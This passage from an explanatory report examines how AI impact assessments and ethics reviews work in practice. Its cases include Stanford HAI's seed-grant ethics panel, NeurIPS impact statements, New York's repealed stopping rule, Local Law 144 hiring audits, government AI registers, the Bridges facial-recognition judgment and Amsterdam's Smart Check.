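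The interval is wide because the sample is small. The percentages are consistent with about 26 respondents, so the 58% represents about 15 people. The interval also doesn't account for the 12 projects that didn't answer. If one person from each had said the review made no difference, the share would have been about 40%.

A project counted as "influenced" may also have changed very little. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change they had made to their project. One had made privacy the main research question in a study of buildings and well-being. Six others were still at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work. Five thought it had changed nothing, and one had already collected the data that the panel asked about.

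Self-reports like these can show that researchers found the review tolerable and how it affected them. One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking up bad uses for their technology, because they didn't want to embarrass themselves in front of the panel. But the reports can't show how many projects would have changed without the review. The researchers answered only after the review, so nobody knows what they thought about ethics before it, and there was no comparison group. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a few people had applied to the programme because of the review. Everyone in the survey had written a proposal that HAI wanted to fund, which probably made them judge the paperwork more favourably.

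A funder could get better evidence without exempting any project from review. It could send the panel's comments to a random half of the low-risk projects before the researchers finalise their plans, and to the other half afterwards. Readers who didn't know which projects had received comments early could then compare the plans. A clear difference would show that the review changes designs, but not whether it reduces harm to the public.

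The panel's written comments provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The table shows how many of the 35 seed proposals raised each main risk and how often the panel added a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

| Risk | Applicants' statements | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Data or participants that don't represent the population | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the institutional review board | 14 | 6 |
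| Leaving affected people out of the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by hostile users | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society as a whole | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel found at least one new risk in 26 of the 35 proposals, which is a good reason to have outsiders read them. Applicants were good at noticing gaps in their data, a familiar problem in AI research, but often missed how their work could harm a particular group.

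The panel was less helpful with solutions. It suggested specific ways to reduce a risk for only six projects, and researchers complained that they needed more guidance. One medical researcher said, "the hard stuff is figuring out how important a particular ethical concern is".

The survey also supports making the review compulsory. Among researchers whose projects passed without a further exchange, 37% would go through it again only if they had to. A voluntary review would lose them, and probably many researchers who had never tried one. Michael Bernstein, one of the founders, recalls in Stanford University's *Q&A* that he had expected substantial pushback about red tape. He didn't get it, perhaps partly because of the money on offer.

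### From 41 proposals to more than 160

By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in total, from over 250 researchers. Stanford HAI (2024) gave these figures in a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government research funder that had asked for advice on research ethics.

The team had changed the statement in response to the complaints about guidance. A template now leads applicants through specific questions, such as whose interests the project leaves out and what would happen if the tool malfunctioned. One group of researchers, who wanted to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, used the template's examples and realised that their tool could also help somebody design poisons. The panel wanted stronger safeguards than the researchers first proposed. They consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, found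 the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for more help. The panel then began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

Bias was the most common risk, raised in 80% of HAI projects, followed by deliberate misuse (61%), worsening inequality (60%) and loss of privacy (45%). Misuse seems to have become a much more frequent concern since the first year, but the team has changed its categories, and applicants are more likely to mention a risk if the template suggests it.

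The main administrative difficulty is finding enough people with the time and expertise to read the proposals. David Magnus, another founder, contrasts reviewing 35 or 40 proposals with reviewing 400 or 4,000. If two people each spent an hour on every proposal, 4,000 proposals would take 8,000 hours, or about four people's full-time work for a year, before any meetings or replies. A national funder could afford four salaries, but no four people would know enough about medicine, robotics, education and policing to do the job.

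The team therefore advised the NSF to add one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels rather than set up a separate process. The NSF already makes applicants describe how their work could benefit society, and the team proposed that they describe possible harm in the same place. This would be cheaper, but it could lose the exchange between the panel and the researchers, which seems to be the most useful part of Stanford's version. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) share this concern in their editorial *Looking Beyond the IRB*, warning that a larger scheme could turn into a perfunctory checklist. They suggest that funders pay researchers extra when a safeguard is expensive.

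Stanford HAI kept the review requirement in its *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* and *2026 Seed Grants* calls. The 2026 call is for about 25 projects of up to $75,000 each, and applicants had to submit a two-page proposal and a one-page ethics statement by 18 August 2026. The call also lists the panel's recommendations among the criteria for choosing projects, so a careless statement could lead to rejection. The panel has also received requests to review projects outside the grant process, according to The Stanford Daily, and its staff have begun expanding the review beyond HAI.

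### The conference statement that withheld no money

In 2020, while Stanford was setting up its panel, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required everyone who submitted a paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", including "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences" (quoted in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, 2021). The requirement was not tied to a grant, and it applied to more than 9,000 submissions, according to *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020).

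The conference could reject a paper, but it didn't do so solely because of a poor impact statement. Reviewers could also flag ethical concerns. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, report that 13 technically strong papers went to ethics advisers as a result. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revised the statement or removed problematic data. The research was finished by then, so a reviewer who disliked the design could no longer change it.

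*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Half were no longer than 138 words, and the shortest were just "Not applicable". About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. The share was about 25% in theory and 1% in research on the social aspects of machine learning. Researchers tended to write more about benefits than harm. But some took the task seriously, and the longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

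Stanford's applicants wrote about a page each, and more than half of those surveyed felt that the review had influenced their projects. The money at stake may have contributed, but Stanford's scheme also differed from NeurIPS's in other ways. Stanford's applicants had to propose safeguards, got comments from at least two professors and could still change their projects. NeurIPS gave its researchers little guidance, and many of them worked on mathematics with no obvious use. The comparison shows that merely requiring researchers to write something produces uneven results, but it can't separate the effect of money from the effect of feedback.

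NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist after one year. NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist and tells researchers to consider possible harm, but it doesn't require a separate section on it. Researchers can discuss harm anywhere in the paper within the page limit. The 2020 statement didn't count towards that limit, so they now have more reason to keep the discussion short. The conference can also reject or withdraw papers that violate its code of ethics.

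The checklist includes a question about whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society, and researchers may answer "No" if they explain why. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics preprint, has the answer "No", with the explanation that the introduction mentions a benefit but the researchers did not address any negative effects. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), the explanation only describes the study as "a deep benchmark analysis" and doesn't mention society. Two preprints are too few to establish how most researchers respond, and statistical methods may not need a long discussion, but these examples show that researchers can fill in the box while writing very little.

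Since EMNLP 2025, language processing conferences have published a similar completed checklist with each accepted paper, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). This makes the answers easier to check, and a funder could do the same with little effort by publishing the ethics statements of successful applicants.

### An assessment in exchange for health data

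Companies that develop medical AI need patients' data, even if they don't need a research grant. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies data and AI, worked with the National Health Service (NHS) AI Lab on an assessment that companies would have to complete before using medical images held by the NHS.

This requirement gives a public body influence over private developers who have no general duty to disclose the risks of their products. It is easier for a company to find another investor than another national collection of scans. The health service can also tailor the assessment to medicine, for instance by asking whether a tool works equally well for patients of different races. The institute's research suggested that a single form for every sector would miss such details.

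The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (2022) lists seven problems that anyone designing an assessment has to solve, including who should take part and who pays for it, how much to publish, and how to tell a good assessment from a bad one. To judge quality, the institute considered using an independent assessor, but only as a short-term solution. It also suggested repeating the assessment when a company substantially redevelops its model, which would require someone to monitor the company after it had received the data.

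When the institute published this list in February 2022, the NHS AI Lab had committed to a trial. That commitment is not evidence that the assessment worked, or that the health service ever used it routinely or refused data to a company because of it. The institute wanted extensive trials before such assessments became established practice or law. Another data holder can borrow the idea but should test it on a few applications first.

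A city is a data holder too. If the company selling the fraud ranking wants to train it on the benefits department's past claims, the department can require an assessment before handing over any files. The department should settle the conditions then, because changing its mind later won't undo the training, as with San José's street images. Its influence depends on how much the company needs its records. A company that already has claims from ten other cities may decline.

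### Few funders ask about harm

Research funders commonly ask applicants about the effects of their work, but mostly about the benefits. Prunkl and colleagues found that the wording of application rules at the NSF, the United Kingdom's main research funder and the European Union's research programme tends to focus on public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to disclose risks.

A British funder once required nanoscience researchers to list environmental, health, social and ethical risks in a grant application. Very few wrote about the environment, and none wrote about future effects on society. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and in interviews some admitted feeling "out of their depth". Making a risk assessment a condition of funding can get researchers to complete it, but it doesn't teach them how. The applicants who looked further ahead had brought in specialists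 from other disciplines.

The European Union has more experience than most funders of reviewing ethics before awarding money. Under Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, every applicant completed an ethics checklist, and only those who declared a problem had to explain further, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. For proposals in line for funding, staff at the European Research Council, one of the programme's funding bodies, usually did a preliminary check to decide whether a full screening was needed. At least two outside experts carried out the screening, and serious cases got a more thorough assessment. The process covered research ethics in general and was not designed for AI.

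In projects with complex ethical issues, the council makes the researchers' promised safeguards part of the grant contract, as Waeiss and colleagues describe. Stanford's panel cannot do this. If the stress-sensing team had such a contract, the funder could treat a missing explanation in a paper as a breach of the grant's terms.

Governments can also withhold money from a whole type of research. In May 2025, a US executive order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which the order defines partly by its potential for significant societal consequences. Such experiments can make a virus spread more easily. In *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025) write that the order relies on biosafety committees at research institutions to identify and report their institutions'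 projects. They served on the earlier federal review boards, which included a bioethicist, and recommend several layers of review. The order does not concern AI, but it has the same weakness as Canada's questionnaire, because an institution that wants the money helps decide whether its own project is dangerous.

There are few clear examples of funders that make AI grants conditional on an assessment of harm to society, and people who recommend the idea keep citing Stanford. *Vulnerability in research ethics* calls on funders to require ethical reflection from the proposal to the final report, and presents Stanford's review as a success. *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence in Advancing Participatory Science* reports that "some grant-making organizations" have a separate ethics review, and also gives Stanford as its example. These articles would probably have had more examples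 if foundations or government programmes for cities commonly did the same. A funder may still ask for an assessment under another name, so a city that applies for a grant should read the conditions.

### Reports on what a grant achieved

Funders much more often want to know afterwards what their money achieved, as Prince George's County and the City of Welland do. The word "impact" can appear in both kinds of document. HAI's 2026 call requires one of each:

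| | Ethics and society statement | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| When it is due | With the application | 30 days after the project ends |
| What it covers | Possible harm and how the team will reduce it | Findings, impact, future plans and publications |
| What HAI uses it for | Deciding whether the project is ready for funding | Showing the value of its grants |
| Can it still change the project? | Yes | No |

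Applicants can usually tell from the deadline whether a funder wants a community impact report or an algorithmic impact assessment. A report due after the money has been spent is almost certainly about results, and it can leave out harm. For example, a benefits department could truthfully report that a grant for its fraud-ranking system had halved the backlog, without mentioning the single parents who lost a month's rent money.

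HAI could still connect the two documents. The Stanford team told the NSF that funders should judge a project's success partly by whether it had contributed to any harm. In the review's first year, the team also planned to re-examine each project annually as part of the researchers' report to HAI. The 2026 call doesn't list the promised safeguards among the things a final report should contain. HAI could add a question about which promises the researchers kept, which would give it firmer evidence than a survey about whether the review had influenced them.

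## Approval, publication and enforcement

Stanford's institute can withhold a grant until researchers have responded to its panel. A benefits department usually already has its budget, so a written assessment of its fraud-ranking system changes little unless someone else can reject the system, read the assessment or penalise the department for ignoring it.

### Who can say no

Most schemes leave the decision to one of four people or bodies:

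| Who decides | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The head of the department | Knows the service and answers for its mistakes | Usually wants the system |
| A central office, as in San José | Sees proposals from every department and learns from earlier ones | Belongs to the same administration and can become a bottleneck |
| The elected council, as in Seattle | Votes in public, and residents can vote its members out | Has little time or technical knowledge, and rarely refuses |
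| An outside regulator | Doesn't depend on the city for its budget or staff | Has to cover many cities and knows less about local services |

A city can have a central office decide on low-risk systems, such as a permit chatbot, and the council decide on high-risk ones, such as a fraud ranking. This leaves the council more time for the cases that need it. But the risk rating then determines who decides, so a department shouldn't be able to set the rating for its own system.

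The rule should also say what happens if nobody decides by the deadline. Where a missed deadline stops a tool, as in the ACLU's model bill, the council can end a controversial programme by not voting, and residents can lose a useful service because of a backlog. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed office will approve systems it has never looked at. When a system can cut off somebody's income, wrongly stopping it is easier to correct than wrongly approving it.

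Approval can also have an end date. If the council approves the fraud ranking for 12 months, the department has to report the ranking's error rates to the council to keep using it after that. Without an end date, critics have to persuade the council to reopen its decision.

### New York State's rule for stopping biased tools

New York State twice passed a law under which an assessment could stop the use of a tool without a vote. The later version, section 503 of the State Technology Law, was part of a bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025). Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 501* (2026) shows that this version would have covered counties, cities, towns, villages and school districts.

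According to New York State Senate's *Impact assessments* (2025), the assessment had to contain:

- the tool's objectives and an evaluation of whether it can achieve them
- a summary of its algorithms, its design and its training data
- tests for accuracy, fairness, bias and discrimination, with mitigation for any differences between groups
- cybersecurity, privacy, health and safety risks, and foreseeable misuse
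- the sensitive and personal data the tool needs, and how the agency uses and stores it
- the procedure, if there is one, for telling people about the tool and their rights

The groups the agency had to compare included those defined by race, sex, disability, family status and lawful source of income, so the benefits department would probably have had to test how its ranking treats single parents. Someone responsible for human review of the tool had to sign the assessment. The agency had to repeat the assessment at least every two years, and before any change that might alter the tool's results. If the assessment found "discriminatory or biased outcomes", the agency had to stop using the tool and any information it had produced.

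No agency has to follow this rule, although some copies of the law suggest otherwise. The state senate's copy from December 2025 gives 12 December 2026 as the starting date. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 503* is marked "Repealed July 1, 2028", which implies that the section applies until then. New York State Senate's *Automated Decision-making In Government Agencies* (2026) still shows Article 5, which contains section 503, but the table of contents in its *State Technology Law* (2026) ends at Article 4, even though both pages have the same revision date, 27 February 2026.

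The table of contents is right. The first section of an amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repeals Article 5, and the bill became law on 13 February 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08831*. The same act makes the whole December law expire on 1 July 2028, which probably explains the misleading note.

Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 403* (2025) contains the first version, an almost identical stopping rule for state agencies from a 2024 law. Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reports that on 14 February 2025, before the rule took effect, Hochul signed a bill removing it. Under New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by covered entities* (2026), local governments now only have to publish a yearly list of automated hiring tools, "to the extent feasible". The first list is due by 30 December 2026 and does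 not cover fraud rankings.

A stopping rule would prevent a department from publishing alarming figures and continuing with the project anyway. Claimants also wouldn't need a lawyer to make the department act. But the rule gives the people who test the tool a strong reason not to find bias, because reporting it could end a project their department has spent years on.

A department that wants to keep its tool could run a test too small to reliably detect unequal error rates, then truthfully report that it found no significant difference. Suppose a tool that ranks claims by fraud risk wrongly flags 10% of single parents' honest claims and 5% of everyone else's. If the department tests 1,000 honest claims from each group, it has about a 99% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 100 claims from each group, the chance falls to about one in four.

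Section 503 didn't set a minimum sample size, define how large a difference counts as bias, or require an outsider to do the testing. It also didn't cover what would replace the tool. If investigators choosing claims by hand wrongly flag 15% of single parents and the tool wrongly flags fewer, switching off the tool makes things worse for single parents.

A city could fix much of this by specifying which groups to compare, the sample size and the largest acceptable difference, and by treating an inadequate test the same way as a bad result. The department would then gain nothing by testing less. Another bill on the New York State Senate's website would similarly require a system to pass a civil rights audit by a neutral third party before a government body may acquire or use it. The auditor could still be too lenient if the vendor chooses and pays them, so the city should choose and pay the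 auditor itself.

Neither of New York's rules requiring agencies to stop using biased tools took effect, so nobody knows whether agencies would have complied or stopped finding bias.

### What to publish

According to Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 504* (2026), the repealed law also required an agency to send its assessment to the governor and the leaders of the legislature at least 30 days before using the tool, and to post it online. The agency could redact information to protect public safety, privacy or its own systems if it explained how it had reached that decision. A separate exception covered fraud-detection technology, so the benefits department could have redacted much of its report.

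That exception exists because people who know exactly what triggers an investigation can avoid it. A department can fairly keep its cut-off score and the weight of each factor secret for this reason. But the false-alarm rate for single parents would tell those parents a lot without giving fraudsters anything useful. Officials may also write less candidly if they know journalists will read the report, though a city can reduce this problem by publishing the final assessment and keeping early discussions private.

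Many governments publish a register instead of the assessments. A register costs less and lets readers compare systems quickly, but it may leave out the information that affected people need most.

Canada's federal government released its first AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and 44% were still in development. The entries describe what a system does, who developed it and what it should achieve, but they rarely explain how staff learn to use it or what staff do when it is wrong. Many don't mention uncertainty.

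One entry covers a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods. The tool uses 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but the entry contains almost no information about how officers review its results. A traveller can't tell from the entry whether a flag is only a suggestion or always leads to a check.

The researchers also found few completed impact assessments in the register. They cite a separate study in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment. Departments didn't necessarily break the rules in the other 96% of cases, because Canada's directive doesn't cover some tools, such as a translation tool for staff. To make this clear, the register could show whether the directive applies to each system and, if it does, link to the assessment.

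Immigration officials use a tool called Chinook to process visa and permit applications, but an applicant who searches the register for that name will find nothing. Das and colleagues can't tell whether the government left the tool out or listed it under another name. The study examined only what departments wrote, so it can't show how well they train their staff or supervise the systems.

### What changes between editions

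Readers can only see what a government has removed from a register by comparing editions. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares three yearly releases of the US government's AI inventory, which grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. Agencies left fewer required answers blank over time, but some details disappeared.

In 2025, agencies had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals only for deployed systems that they themselves had rated "high-impact". The researchers could identify 2025 entries for 272 of the systems that agencies had considered a risk to rights or safety in 2024, and 44 of these were no longer in the top category. Agencies moved 28 of the 44 straight to "not high-impact", which did not require an explanation, and gave no explanation for 18 of them.

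A middle category required a written justification, but all 32 Justice Department entries in it used the same sentence. One of those entries was for LexisNexis Accurint. The department described the system's outputs identically in both years, but in 2025 it gave the system a lower rating and no longer had to say whether it had done an impact assessment.

Other agencies put off identifying a tool's impacts. Homeland Security was already using a tool to screen job applicants' CVs when it wrote that "potential impacts will be identified during AI Impact Assessment". An assessment that starts after launch can't prevent harm to the first applicants screened.

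Agencies also sometimes left blank a question they had answered the year before, even though the system's rating had not changed. In 2024, the Department of Veterans Affairs disclosed that its Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025, it left that question blank. For 26 of the matched systems, agencies had to say in both years whether they had assessed the system's impact. For nine of these, they answered in 2024 but left the question blank in 2025.

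Some of the missing answers were probably late. Veterans Affairs had 94 of the 102 entries for deployed high-impact systems with no answer about potential impacts. After a deadline in April 2026, it completed its risk-management answers for most of its systems and moved the rest to categories that didn't require them. The government had not given many systems permanent ID numbers, so the researchers had to match them by name and description and may have missed some.

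Das and colleagues recommend permanent ID numbers, a visible history of changes and a reason for every new rating. A city with a few dozen systems could do this in a spreadsheet. Canada plans to replace its register by the end of 2026, so anyone who wants to check it for similar changes should save a copy of the first edition.

European registers have gaps too. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a Dutch study in which more than half of municipalities had registered nothing and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. It also cites research showing that the early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki covered mostly uncontroversial systems and left out welfare fraud detection. But the Dutch study also found that registering a system made civil servants consider its legal basis and whether they could justify it, which can improve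 a system even if no resident reads the entry.

### Local Law 144 and the missing audits

New York City can fine those who violate Local Law 144, which it has enforced since 5 July 2023. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, the employer has published information about the audit, and candidates have received notice.

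The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool recommends 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.7. The employer can publish this figure and keep using the tool, because the law requires an audit but not a good result. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, so the figure could help a rejected candidate in court.

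Employers therefore have less reason to manipulate the test than agencies would have had under section 503, but they do have a reason to claim they don't need one. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that employers have complete discretion over whether the law covers them, and that only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, decided that it didn't cover their tools, or not used any such tools. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The audited tools may have been that fair, but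 employers with worse results may also have chosen not to publish.

New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective" from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had missed, while the department had found one.

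The comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, explains part of the difference. The department had trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Job applicants often didn't know that a tool had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. Enforcement that relies on complaints will therefore mostly catch employers who have disclosed something.

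An employer pays up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation. A full year could cost up to $500 + 364 × $1,500 = $546,500. But the size of the fine makes little difference to an employer who doesn't expect the city to notice. The city could require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses a tool that requires an audit, so that a false "no" would be a violation. Employers without such a tool would then have to fill in a one-question form.

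Fines work less well against a city's own departments, because the money moves from one public account to another. Switching off the system or withholding the vendor's payment would affect the people responsible more directly. Enforcement also depends on finding violations. City & State (2026) reports that the comptroller, in a second audit, criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own AI tools. The city's technology office replied that its latest list under Local Law 35 contained a record number of tools, which shows that agencies are reporting more but not that the list is complete.

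An auditor from another level of government, such as the comptroller, doesn't work for the mayor and can examine records that students can't. But the comptroller can only make recommendations. The comptroller made 13 in the audit of Local Law 144, and it is up to the city to carry them out.

### The Bridges judgment

A court can declare the use of a system unlawful. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, sued South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition on two occasions, in December 2017 and March 2018. He lost in the High Court, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three grounds:

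- The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.
- The data protection impact assessment was deficient. The police had written it on the basis that the technology did not infringe people's right to private life, so they had not properly assessed the risks to that right or the measures needed to address them.
- The police had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

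The last ground matters to any agency whose vendor withholds information. For commercial reasons, the manufacturer had been unwilling to reveal details of its training data. The judges found this understandable but held that the police still had their own legal duty to check for bias. A benefits department in England could expect a similar ruling if it told a court that its vendor had refused to share test results.

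The poor assessment was only part of the case. The court rejected Bridges's argument that the police's use of live facial recognition had been disproportionate, so they could continue using it if they wrote clearer rules, assessed the risks properly and investigated bias. British police still use the technology, as the Lewisham assessment shows.

Lawsuits let the people affected start the process themselves, and judges don't depend on the agency. But Bridges had to wait more than two and a half years after the first use, and had the support of Liberty, a campaign group. Few benefit claimants could wait that long or find such support. The threat of a lawsuit can also make reports longer without making them more useful, since agencies try to cover every point that a judge might raise.

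### Signs of a failed assessment

A council member or journalist can find many failures without technical knowledge, often by comparing dates and reading two reports side by side. No sign in the table proves that something went wrong, so the table also gives a harmless explanation for each sign and something to request from the department.

| Sign | What may have gone wrong | Harmless explanation | What to ask for |
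|---|---|---|---|
| The report has a later date than the contract | The department had already decided to buy | The contract covers only a trial, or the report is an update | The first draft, and the clause that lets the city withdraw |
| The report names no decision-maker | Nobody accepted responsibility for the remaining risks | The city publishes job titles but not names | The approver's position, the date and the reasons |
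| Several answers or reports contain the same text | The author described a type of system without examining this one | The systems share a safeguard | A fact about this system alone, such as its false-alarm rate |
| The system has changed but the report has not | The tests apply to an older version or a narrower use | The change was cosmetic | The vendor's list of versions, and the date of the last test |
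| The report cites annexes that the city has not published | The evidence is weak or doesn't exist | The annexes contain personal data or trade secrets | A list of everything withheld, with a reason for each item |
| The risk rating has fallen without a reason | The department wanted to avoid a safeguard | The legal definition changed | The old and new answers side by side |
| The report promises to identify the effects later | The system went live before anyone had studied them | The system is still at the design stage | A deadline, and the name of the person who can stop the launch |

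## Whether assessments change outcomes

A council member who compares dates and versions can often tell that an assessment is poor, but not whether a good one would have helped anyone. People who argue about whether assessments work may mean any of five outcomes, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Outcome | What it means | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
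| Assessment done | The department completed and filed it | Registers and counts of published reports | Whether anybody thought about the answers |
| Done well | The answers are relevant, reasoned and true | Graded documents, such as the ten Dutch ones | Whether the department acted on them |
| Project changed | The department or vendor altered the data, the design or the rules of use | Surveys such as Stanford's, or a comparison of drafts | Whether the change would have happened anyway |
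| Decision changed | Somebody refused the system, stopped it or set conditions | Voting records, such as those in Seattle and California | Proposals that departments dropped before a vote |
| People better off | Fewer people lose money, time or freedom because of a mistake | Error rates and successful appeals, before and after | What else changed in the same period |

A project can change without a good assessment, for instance because a journalist called the department. A thorough assessment of a harmless permit chatbot should change very little. A changed decision doesn't always leave people better off.

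There is the least evidence on whether assessments make people better off. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that researchers have written a great deal about public-sector AI in employment and welfare but have independently evaluated comparatively few systems in use. Its own audit of a public employment agency needed five years of real decisions. Such an audit measures how a system treats people, but it does not show whether an assessment made that treatment better or worse.

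### Counting assessments

Canada's directive took effect in April 2019. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reports that the Globe and Mail found departments had submitted only one assessment in the directive's early days, and it came from the Treasury Board itself. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, reported 22 by August 2024, or about four a year.

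Kaye reports that nearly half of the published assessments were for systems at the immigration department. So the rest of the government had published about a dozen. The directive applies to about 97 institutions, so more than 80 of them had probably published none.

Some of the 80 institutions may have had nothing to assess, so they didn't necessarily all break the rules. To measure compliance, somebody would have to decide whether the directive covers each of the 409 register entries that Das and colleagues analysed.

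Governments have much longer experience with other kinds of assessment. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review from 2021, covers environmental, equality, health, regulatory and rural assessments in five countries. Compliance varied widely:

- In the United Kingdom, between 92% and 100% of the regulations that needed an assessment had one between 2002 and 2004.
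- In Ireland, the government published more than 200 bills between March 2011 and December 2015 and prepared regulatory assessments for nearly half.
- In the Netherlands, officials assessed the effects on gender equality of at least 22 policies in ten years, out of hundreds of new policies each year.
- In Sweden, agencies wrote almost 10,000 regulatory assessments in five years, but the overwhelming majority were only a few sentences long.

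The Swedish figure shows that a count can mean little. A city could also reach a high count by assessing the wrong systems. Irish officials mostly applied "poverty proofing", a check on how a policy affects poor people, to policies meant to reduce poverty, although it was supposed to catch harm from policies on other subjects. A city would make the same mistake if it assessed its chatbot and translation software but not its fraud ranking.

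Many assessments also started too late. Radaelli (2009), whom the Scottish Government cites, found that British regulatory assessments from 2005 to 2007 often lacked a systematic comparison of alternatives, which suggested that officials had already chosen one. The OECD found the same problem in the Netherlands in 2020.

The reviewers warn that much of this literature is old and that academics find it easier to criticise than to praise, so their summary may be too gloomy. They found one encouraging change in Ireland, where lawsuits over poor environmental assessments of plans, together with pressure from the Environmental Protection Agency, brought more sectors into the process.

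### What older assessments changed

Harris and colleagues (2013) analysed 47 health impact assessments in Australia and New Zealand. According to the Scottish Government, many had led to real changes. This is among the better results for any type of assessment. But in some cases, officials had ordered the assessment to support a decision they had already largely made, or had adopted the convenient recommendations and ignored the difficult ones.

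An earlier European study of health assessments offers a way to separate these cases. It asks whether the decision changed in line with the assessment, and whether the decision-makers acknowledged the assessment:

| | Decision changed | Decision did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessment acknowledged** | Direct effect: officials changed, postponed or dropped the plan because of it | General effect: officials gave reasons for not following it, or became more aware of the problem |
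| **Assessment not acknowledged** | Opportunistic effect: officials would have made the change anyway | No effect: officials ignored or dismissed it |

Only a direct effect clearly counts as success. Half of the 54 policy assessments in that study never reached decision-makers. The grid is easy to use, but it relies on what officials acknowledge. A minister may credit an assessment to make a decision look careful, and a department that fixes an embarrassing fault may never mention the assessment that revealed it.

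Dunlop and colleagues (2012) examined how governments used 31 regulatory assessments from the EU and the United Kingdom. Some assessments had several uses, so the counts overlap. Officials used 13 to understand the problem better and 13 politically, to control the bureaucracy or handle a conflict. They used 16 perfunctorily, and five helped inform the people whom the government was consulting. Understanding a problem better is not the same as improving the policy, so the 13 assessments that improved understanding shouldn't all be counted as having changed a project.

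Selbst explains why organisations tend to comply with a duty like this without changing much. He distinguishes two goals of an algorithmic impact assessment: to make developers consider harm early enough to prevent it, and to create a record of their choices and tests that regulators and the public can learn from. Only the developers have the knowledge to write the assessment, so the law has to leave them some discretion. A company that worries about profit and lawsuits can use that discretion to write a legally safe document and leave the product unchanged.

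He therefore expects the first goal to succeed mainly in organisations that already feel a social obligation. The second can succeed with partial compliance, because outsiders can learn something even from an incomplete record. He doesn't think assessments will be enough by themselves, and he admits that they could be a mistake if lawmakers get only one chance to regulate.

Selbst writes about private companies, but city departments have similar reasons to be cautious, since they want to finish projects and avoid scandals. The theory also explains why a survey of willing participants can have favorable results while voting records show few refusals. The argument about records depends on the form's questions, though, because a future regulator can learn more from a paragraph on why a department chose its data than from "Yes" in a drop-down menu.

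### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to assess a welfare model before relying on it. In 2019, it began designing Smart Check to help decide which welfare applications needed an investigation. Investigators can request bank statements, summon applicants and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. More than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

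Amsterdam expected its welfare model to select fewer people and find more errors among them. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought up to 125 people could avoid debt collection. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, which three news organisations investigated together after the city gave them several versions of the model.

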